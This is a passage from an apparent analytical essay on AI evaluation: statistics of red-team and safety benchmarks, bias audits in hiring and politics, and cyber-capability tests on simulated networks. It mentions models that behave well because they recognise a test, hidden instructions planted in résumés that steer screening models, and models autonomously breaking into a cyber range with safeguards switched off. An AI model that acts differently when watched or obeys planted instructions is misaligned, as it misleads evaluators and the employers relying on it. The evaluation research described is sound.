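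The published figures may also measure the wrong thing. In 2023, Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive responses, and as Kaur points out, the number of prompts doesn't show how many of the 1,640 responses were this harmful.

A skilled red team can learn more from far fewer trials if it succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. The same drop would take about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a high attack success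 rate doesn't prove that a test is good.

To find out how well its campaign detects unsafe models, a red team has to try it on models that it knows to be unsafe. Laboratories often build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report the results. A hundred prompts from one expert, each adapted to the last response, count as only one trial. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the campaign's failure is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

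### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

When each prompt is marked as a pass or a fail, one that fails once in 10,000 tries will usually get the same mark as one that never fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times each. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5 7B also scored 1.6% on its most likely answers, but gave at least one harmful answer to 64% of the requests over 10,000 tries, so the usual test did not show this difference between the two models.

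Running every prompt 10,000 times is impractical, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which deliberately oversamples a rare outcome and then corrects for the oversampling. It matched the brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents another method that improves on direct sampling, by repeatedly shifting effort to unfinished answers that look more likely to end in a failure.

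Evaluators also need to know about prompts they have not tried. In the Anthropic paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance of a bad response for each of a few hundred prompts. They measured how the highest of these chances grew with the number of prompts, and extended the trend. From 900 queries they forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. For most of these forecasts they used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation to find than the chance of any harmful answer.

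These methods ease Kaur's limit because they get more information from each prompt than a pass or a fail. They still require test inputs to resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that adversaries may change their queries in response to the model. A factor of ten is also a wide margin for a developer deciding whether to expect five failures or fifty, though it may be enough to distinguish five from 5,000.

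### Benchmark prompts and real requests

Kaur measured how far benchmark prompts are from ordinary chat by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. On a measure of similarity in wording, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. On a measure of similarity in meaning, they scored 0.19 and 0.055. On both measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

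Some of this gap is unavoidable, because people ask chatbots about everything from recipes to tax forms, and any collection of prompts on a single subject will differ from the average query. But the gap does show that the failure rate on these benchmarks can't be used as an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. It doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks, because prompts written to imitate attackers should differ from ordinary chat and may be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks.

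A test with no failures doesn't show that failures in use will be rare, however many prompts it has, unless something links those prompts to what users send. For example, a model that fails every request in Welsh could pass a million prompts in English and still fail every user of a Welsh-language service. Replaying real conversations is one way to provide that link.

Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Even these small differences in wording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A refusal may therefore show only that the model has learned to refuse a particular wording. Kaur recommends that evaluators report how results vary between equivalent wordings, and how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than familiar ones.

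Few benchmarks are designed to reveal such differences. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined risks that the field already knows about. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar kinds of failure. Five draw on problems that researchers have documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treat as safety risks, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for failures that nobody has anticipated. Of the 210 benchmarks, 89% use fixed data. The 68% that rely on single exchanges would miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. About two-thirds of the benchmarks do not say which risks they leave out.

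The authors assigned these categories by hand and describe the counts as indicative. A fixed test of known risks is also useful because a developer can run it on every version of a model and notice when something gets worse. But it measures only the risks on its list, and a developer who trains a model against that list will improve the model's score more than its behaviour elsewhere.

### Weighting failures by real prevalence

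Yu and colleagues correct for the mix of prompts by multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of AIR 2024 by that category's share of queries in WildChat, as they did for Claude 3 Haiku. That model dates from 2024, so the example illustrates the method and says little about current models. The two swapped results in the paper's main table also need recalculating, because the appendix gives different refusal rates for those categories:

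| | Sexual content | Violence and extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real queries | 5.93% | 0.79% |
| Not refused, main table | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| Product printed there | 0.0012 | 0.0115 |
| Product recalculated | 0.0090 | 0.0015 |
| Not refused, appendix | 19.4% | 15.2% |
| Product from the appendix | 0.0115 | 0.0012 |

The appendix is probably right, because its products follow from its inputs and the main table lists the same refusal rates and products under the wrong headings. If so, Haiku refused sexual requests slightly less often than violent ones, and answered a sexual request about once in 87 queries and a violent one about once in 830. With either set of refusal rates, Haiku answered several times as many sexual requests as violent ones.

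Weighting by prevalence can change the ranking of models when an evaluator adds categories together. Yu and colleagues say that it preserves the ranking, but that is true only within one category. The appendix has figures for two other models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Opus refused 85% of prompts and Llama 83% when self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence were weighted equally. When the categories were weighted by prevalence, Opus answered about 200 requests of these kinds in every 10,000 queries and Llama about 137. Opus refused more often in three of the four categories but less often for sexual requests, which were by far the most common.

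The calculation assumes that a model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark prompts. This is doubtful because a language model wrote most of the AIR 2024 prompts, which people then reviewed, whereas the real sexual requests may include a lot of mild romantic fiction. If the model answered 60% of the real requests, the estimate for sexual content would be three times too low. The method also assumes that WildChat's users resemble the product's users, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is not a representative sample.

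The calculation also treats every answer as harmful. AIR 2024 gives ambiguous responses half marks, but its refusal rate counts only responses with full marks, so the calculation counts ambiguous responses as failures. Even many full answers hurt nobody. Suppose that one in 1,000 answers to sexual requests does harm, against one in 50 answers to violent ones. Answers to violent requests would then cause about twice as much harm as answers to sexual ones, although the model gives them far less often. The weighted figure is best read as a rough estimate of how often users get a certain kind of answer, and it needs a separate estimate of how much harm those answers do.

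### Measuring the disposition itself

The prevalence method corrects the mix of categories but not the mix of requests within each one. If evaluators could measure a model's disposition separately from the test's difficulty, they could predict its failure rate on any mix of requests whose difficulty they knew. For example, the model that slightly prefers red pots might fail 73% of choices between nearly equal sums and 2% of choices between very different ones. An evaluator who had measured that preference could work out that the model would fail about 37% of the time on a test with equal numbers of each, and about 2.7% of the time for users who face a close choice only once in 100 times.

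Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer the best evidence so far that this can work. They studied four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote a scale from −3 to +3 for each propensity and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, mark the range of levels at which a test taker could succeed on each task. They then wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions per propensity, so that a wrong answer would reflect the propensity more than a lack of ability, and estimated the level that best explained each model's right and wrong answers.

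To check the estimates, the researchers instructed twelve models to lean one way or the other by set amounts. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was harder to shift, and for one model the correlation was only 0.12. The check suggests that the method detects real changes in behaviour. It also means that a measured disposition applies to a model under particular instructions, which a company that builds a product on the model may change.

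They then tested whether propensities help predict which tasks a model will get right. They trained a statistical predictor on labels for 18 abilities that each task requires, and compared it with one that also had propensity labels. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, adding the label for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69.

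A harder test used six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity. When the predictor had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the propensity labels added 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.38). When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen, they added 0.019 (p = 0.0068), and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. An increase of 0.019 means that the predictor correctly ordered about 19 more of every 1,000 pairs of a success and a failure.

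This gain is small, but it appears on tasks unlike those in the test, where evaluators most need help. The evidence for measuring a model's own disposition is less direct, because the predictor was given added labels on the tasks, not the model's measured propensity. It also predicted success on questions with known answers, such as those in law school admission tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when models work on long tasks or deal with people, but they have not yet tested this.

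## Bias audits: contrived prompts, paired applications and real requests

Tests for bias show how much a model's measured tendencies can depend on the task. Here, a model is biased if it treats people differently because of traits such as sex or race, repeats stereotypes about them, or slants its answers politically. Researchers have looked for bias in single sentences, invented job applications, employers' records and people's conversations with chatbots. Single sentences are the easiest to test, but it is hard to tell from them whether anyone who uses the model would be worse off.

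### Contrived prompts

In one common test, the tester gives a model the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks whom "he" refers to, then repeats the question with "she" in place of "he". If the model picks the physician with more confidence when the pronoun is "he", the tester counts the difference as bias.

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot such a question. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, called such tests "trick tests" and checked whether they predict bias in more realistic work. The researchers had seven models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM) write bedtime stories, short profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. Each text was about a person in one of 40 occupations. They generated at least 30 texts for each task and occupation,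 and counted pronouns to decide whether the person was male or female.

They scored the contrived and realistic tasks in the same three ways. For each occupation, let *m* be the probability of a male result and *f* the probability of a female one.

- *Neutrality* is the average of |m − f|, which is zero if both sexes are equally likely in every occupation.
- *Skew* is the average of m − f, which is positive if the model favours men overall.
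- *Stereotype* is the average of s − a, where *s* is the probability of a result that fits the stereotype and *a* that of one that goes against it.

Skew and neutrality scores can give different results for the same model. If a model made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, and gave each other occupation a single gender too, its skew could be zero while its neutrality score was as bad as possible.

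Among the Llama models, the middle size had the least bias on all three contrived measures. In the realistic tasks, it had the least bias in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the average of three expected from picking one of the three models at random. But with only nine comparisons, a contrived test that had a 50% chance of picking the least biased model each time would still get two or fewer right about 9% of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a strong link between contrived and realistic results than against a weak one. The least biased model also varied between realistic tasks, so a test on bedtime stories would not reliably identify the best model for writing user profiles.

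Those models are long out of date, but later work also found that measured bias varies with the task and the wording. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, describes a request for 5 "ECE" projects, an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's choice between the two varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5". *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites an audit of decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and the order of the options mattered about as much as the demographic differences it was meant to measure.

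### Paired applications

In a paired audit, the model makes a decision about a person. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In the best-known experiment, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

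In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 language models screen job candidates. The study used 6,006 real US job postings to build 24,024 pairs of candidates, matched on education, work history, age and gender. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models read each profile separately and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

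The gap depends only on pairs in which the two candidates received different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted the white-named candidate and rejected the Black-named one in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. To check whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts one, squares the result and divides by the sum of the counts. The result is 509²/1,396, or about 186, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

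None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for gender also reversed. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

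Gao and colleagues think changes in training after 2023 caused the reversal, which is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023. Model size may also matter, since a small Llama model from July 2024 had the largest gap in favour of Black names and a much larger one from November had no significant gap. Whatever the cause, an employer who read an audit of GPT-3.5-turbo and then switched to a newer model would probably be guarding against bias in the wrong direction.

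Gaps in percentage points can mislead when acceptance rates differ. In the 2004 experiment, about 6.5% of Black-named applicants received callbacks, 3.2 points below the rate for white-named applicants, so their chances were a third lower. If a model accepted 90% of white-named candidates, a gap of 2.12 points would lower a Black-named candidate's chances by only about 2%.

The test also differs from any employer's screening system. The prompt included the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, and required a one-word answer. The researchers also switched off the reasoning that the GPT-5 models can do before answering. An employer may instead ask for scores or rankings, set its own requirements, and have a recruiter review the results.

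Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use in hiring as a property of the whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and permissions. They gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six formats, among them pass or fail, a numerical score, and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models chose between two candidates, the order of the résumés significantly affected the choice. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias associated with names. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' findings, because 210 résumés may be too few to reveal gaps of one point.

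Configuration had a large effect on security. Some résumés contained hidden instructions to the model. These instructions succeeded about 96% of the time in the least protected setup, but the rate fell below 6% when the system separated résumé text from its own instructions and stated the rules clearly.

An employer's choice of cutoff can change the effect of a bias even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model scores candidates from one group 1 point lower than equally qualified candidates from another.

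| Share of the favoured group that passes | Share of the other group that passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 |

The one-point penalty has a larger effect when an employer is selective, because a larger share of the applicants who pass score close to the cutoff. A model answering a yes-or-no prompt applies an implicit cutoff, and there is no reason to expect it to match a particular employer's.

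### Records of real decisions

New York City requires employers to check automated hiring tools against records of their use. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rule, which took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

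The central figure in these audits is the *impact ratio*, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In its worked example, 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) move forward, the highest rate of any racial group, compared with 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

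Under the *four-fifths rule* in US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. By this rule, the invented model in the table above passes at an employer that accepts 10% of the favoured group and fails at one that accepts 1%. The New York rule requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In DCWP's example, seven of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more moved forward, the ratio would be 0.90. The rule lets an auditor exclude a group from the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must justify the exclusion and still give the group's numbers.

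An audit must normally use *historical data*, which means records of the tool's use on real candidates or employees. *Test data*, meaning any other data, may stand in only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. The summary must then explain why the auditor did not use records and where the test data came from. The rule's examples work out as follows:

| The employer or agency | Data the audit may use |
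|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Other employers' records, or test data |
| Has six months of records, too few for a significant result | Pooled records that include its own, or test data |
| Has three years of records, enough for a significant result | Its own records, or pooled records that include them, but not test data |

For an established tool, then, the law calls for evidence about the people the tool has actually assessed. But pooling data from several employers can hide one employer's results. Suppose ten employers of equal size each accept half of their male applicants, and nine of them also accept half of their female applicants. If the tenth accepts only a quarter of its female applicants, its ratio of female to male acceptance rates is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.95. Auditors can also leave out certain records, such as those from a particular period, as long as the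 employer discloses this, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

An impact ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require knowing which applicants were good. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls this an understandable reason for the city's choice, but considers the ratio alone a misleading measure of fairness. A hiring system can select groups at equal rates and still assess individuals poorly. Differences in selection rates can also reflect applicants' experience, schooling or the jobs they apply for.

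A comparison by the hiring-software company Eightfold shows how far the impact ratio can differ from the result of a paired audit. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine general-purpose models score about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. The models could not have reacted to a name, yet their lowest impact ratios for race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. Eightfold's own product scored 0.96, though Eightfold designed the comparison.

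Many of the underlying comparisons show smaller gaps than these minimums. The ratio of 0.77 for GPT-4o compares Native American applicants, the lowest-scoring group, with Asian applicants, the highest-scoring. For Black and white applicants, the groups that Gao and colleagues compared, the rates are 65.9% and 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96. A paired audit isolates the effect of a name, so it is the measure needed to tell whether a model reacts to race. An impact ratio includes every difference between the groups' applications, which makes it the right figure for estimating who will get interviews.

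Neither figure is compared with what recruiters would do without the tool, and the New York rule does not require that comparison. If recruiters alone would select Black applicants at 0.70 times the rate of white applicants, a tool with a ratio of 0.84 reduces the disparity but doesn't remove it.

#### What an overall ratio can hide

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, covering September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy. Analysts at the agency searched a commercial platform for candidates and chose whom to shortlist. Women made up 51.5% of the candidates registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures imply an impact ratio for women of about 0.93, but shortlisting varied considerably by type of job.

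| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing company Eticas.ai, argues that the kind of audit New York requires would have found the system fair. That isn't certain, because the New York rule concerns who moves forward at the stage where the employer uses the tool, which in Barcelona was the shortlist. But the rule would not have required separate ratios for full-time or better-paid jobs.

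The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An impact ratio cannot reveal this absence, because it compares only people who were considered. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that someone may have removed older people from the data before the audit. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, and 24% of records did not list a gender, so the audit cannot show whether the platform, the analysts or the candidates' own histories caused the disparities.

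The gap between men and women also changed over time, falling from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining of a model. The share of candidates shortlisted fell by half over the same period, perhaps because competition for each job increased. An evaluator who tested only the software could have got the same result in both years.

Few employers seem to publish the audits that New York requires. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which 5% had posted a report, and 96% of the posted audits had ratios above 0.80. Employers with low ratios have a reason not to publish, so the published results are weak evidence about the other employers. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

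### When employers share a model

A tool can do much more harm when many employers use it, even if its impact ratio is the same at each one. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of its applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5¹⁰, so about one person is rejected everywhere. If all ten use the same model and cutoff, they all reject the same 500 people. Each employer's records may look the same in both cases.

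*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports the first data on how deployed algorithms treated the same applicants at several employers. The data come from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring assessments, which had 42 models that were each used by more than one company. A model that rejected an applicant at one company also rejected them at the others that used it. An applicant would have to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. In an earlier field experiment, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if the decisions were independent.

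The rejected applicants were suitable for some jobs. In a simulation, each of them would have been recommended by at least one pymetrics model, although many had received no recommendation for any job they had applied for.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared model excludes more people from work than separate models would. Suppose each firm hires the best remaining candidate from a common ranking. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, a candidate it rejected can be the second firm's top choice. If the same number of vacancies get filled, the same number of people stay unemployed, whether or not the firms share a model. Sharing a model will probably change who those people are, and the paper accepts that this would be especially worrying if they came mainly from one race or sex. But it argues that separate models can also exclude a group, for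 instance if each is biased against it in its own way.

The two papers deal with different kinds of hiring. With a fixed cutoff, as in the invented example, an applicant who falls below it stays below it however many others find work. When firms rank candidates and must fill their vacancies, the cutoff falls as the pool shrinks. Even with a fixed cutoff, if there are only 100 jobs for the 1,000 people, 900 will go without a job whether firms decide independently or share a model. But nearly all of the applicants have some chance of an interview when firms decide independently, while half have none when firms share a model. How much worse that is depends on whether a tenth rejection does more harm than a first, which it may well do if long unemployment makes someone harder to employ.

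Employers often share a vendor. As Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use the software, though they may not all use the same settings.

### Replaying real requests under different names

Most people who use a chatbot for job applications are probably writing their own résumé rather than screening other people's. Eloundou and colleagues therefore studied how ChatGPT treats its users. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so they took the first message of real conversations and generated replies as if the user had a different name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

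Another language model judged whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Replies vary even for the same name, so some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the rate at which pairs went against the stereotype. Human raters agreed closely with the model's ratings on gender and less closely on race.

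Across a random sample of English requests, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. For requests to write a story, it was above 2% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and no other model exceeded 1% on any task. The overall rate is lower because most requests give less opportunity for a stereotype. GPT-3.5-turbo's two rates imply that stories made up at most about 5% of requests, unless replies to other requests went against the stereotypes and offset some of them.

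Unlike the contrived prompts and the paired applications, this design uses real requests. It still cannot show how the replies affected anyone. Changing the name also doesn't test whether the model responds to other signals of who the user is, such as subject and writing style. For example, two users called Emily may get different advice because one writes in a dialect.

It is also unclear how much harm a stereotyped story does compared with an unfair rejection. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits of models' decisions concentrate on settings such as hiring and child protection. The study instead samples everyday activities and asks people which cases of bias matter most to them, without assuming that the largest disparities matter most.

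### Political bias and the choice of denominator

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the same grading method on a test and on real traffic. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. Of the five, one is neutral, two lean slightly left or right, and two are emotionally charged. A charged question about immigration, for example, describes the country as being invaded. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as its own or covering only one side.

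The models stayed close to neutral on the neutral and slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on the charged ones, especially those from the left. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, its two older models, and bias scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. OpenAI then graded a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any signs of political bias.

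The 0.107 is a worst-case score on a scale of how biased answers are, and the 0.01% is a share of responses, so their ratio does not show that bias is 1,000 times rarer in use. The scale is also strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

The share for real traffic also has a very large denominator. It includes every recipe, translation and piece of computer code, and hardly any of these could show political bias. OpenAI says that the low rate partly reflects how rare slanted questions are. If only responses on political subjects can show political bias, the highest rate among them that fits OpenAI's estimate is 0.01% divided by their share of all responses:

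| Political share of all responses | Highest possible rate of bias among political responses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100% |

The figure for all traffic could therefore come from a model that is almost always fair on politics or from one that is often biased. The results on neutral questions make the bottom row hard to believe, since OpenAI says typical use resembles the neutral and slightly slanted questions, but they don't show whether the rate is nearer 0.1% or 10%. The overall figure would also fall if requests for code became a larger share of traffic, even if the model's political answers stayed the same.

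A rate of 0.01% is 100 responses in every million, or 100,000 in every billion. If the biased responses were spread evenly, someone who received 1,000 responses a year would have up to about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. The spread is surely uneven, since a person who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets may never see one, while a person who regularly argues with it about immigration may see many.

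Grader errors affect this estimate differently from the estimates discussed earlier. If the grader flags fewer than one response in 10,000, it also wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000, so false alarms cannot be hiding a much higher true rate, but missed cases could. If the grader catches only half of the biased responses, the upper limit doubles to 0.02%.

Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's account of an election needs to know the rate of bias among political responses. A regulator worried about the effect on public opinion needs to know how many responses are biased, who reads them and whether they lean the same way, since 100,000 biased responses that favour one party could matter more than 200,000 split equally between two parties. OpenAI could provide much of this information by publishing the share of responses that concern politics and the rate of bias among them, broken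 down by direction.

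## Dangerous-capability tests and trials of what people can do with AI

When evaluators test for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, they want to know the most the model can do, rather than how it usually behaves, which is what a bias audit measures. So they give the model good tools and plenty of computing time, let it try repeatedly, and often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse.

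An average across attempts would understate what a persistent attacker can achieve, since one success may be enough. A single success also shows that a model can do a task, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. AISI found that the model's performance was still improving at that limit, and expected it to improve further with a higher one. The measured capability therefore depends partly on how many tokens the testers allow.

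### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. It said then that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*, unlike those in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, do not depend on how much computation was used to train a model.

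Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks both questions in turn. It first assesses what a model can do to decide whether the model needs safeguards. It then judges whether the safeguards are good enough by estimating how likely severe harm is when people use the model with them in place. Starting with capability makes sense because a model in development has no outside users. A forecast based on its users would show almost no harm, even though someone might steal the weights.

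In August 2026 OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This wording makes the developer responsible for showing that a model lacks such capabilities. If OpenAI acted only on proof that a model was dangerous, a weak test would be enough to avoid the safeguards.

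By September, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were stress tests, so the results don't show what share of real attackers would succeed. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so what people can get from the model depends partly on whether OpenAI has flagged them.

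### The UK's hardest simulated network

Evaluators often test cyber capabilities on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, without human help in every run they completed. A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The network had been through a security design review, and the institute had not deliberately left a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Eight months earlier, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI says the new results show that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since then.

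Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Safety benchmarks need thousands of prompts to show that a failure is rare, but 12 runs are enough to show that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were 78%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. Because all the runs were on the same network, they give much less evidence about its success rate on others.

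The test was also easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9 rightly concludes that the result does not show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company's network.

Nobody knows how much difference defenders would have made. The Last Ones, the easier range that Mythos Preview completed, has 32 steps. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing each step, an intruder would get through all 32 unnoticed about 19% of the time. Even a team that noticed the attack might not stop it, because an attack that takes five hours could be over before anyone responds. AISI also said in April that its ranges had no penalties for setting off security alerts. The tests therefore didn't reward models for avoiding detection, so a model's behaviour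 in them is a poor guide to how easily defenders would detect it.

Results without safeguards still matter to the public because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, open models were about four months behind the best closed models on narrow cyber tasks and about seven months behind on cyber ranges. If the seven-month gap held, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-2027. That estimate is uncertain because AISI has only a few ranges. In an earlier comparison, AISI warned that its figures could not show whether open models would repeat closed models' latest jumps in capability.

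Attackers can do harm without the most capable model. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that many attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and more numerous. In the expected-harm formula, this is an increase in the number of occasions for harm.

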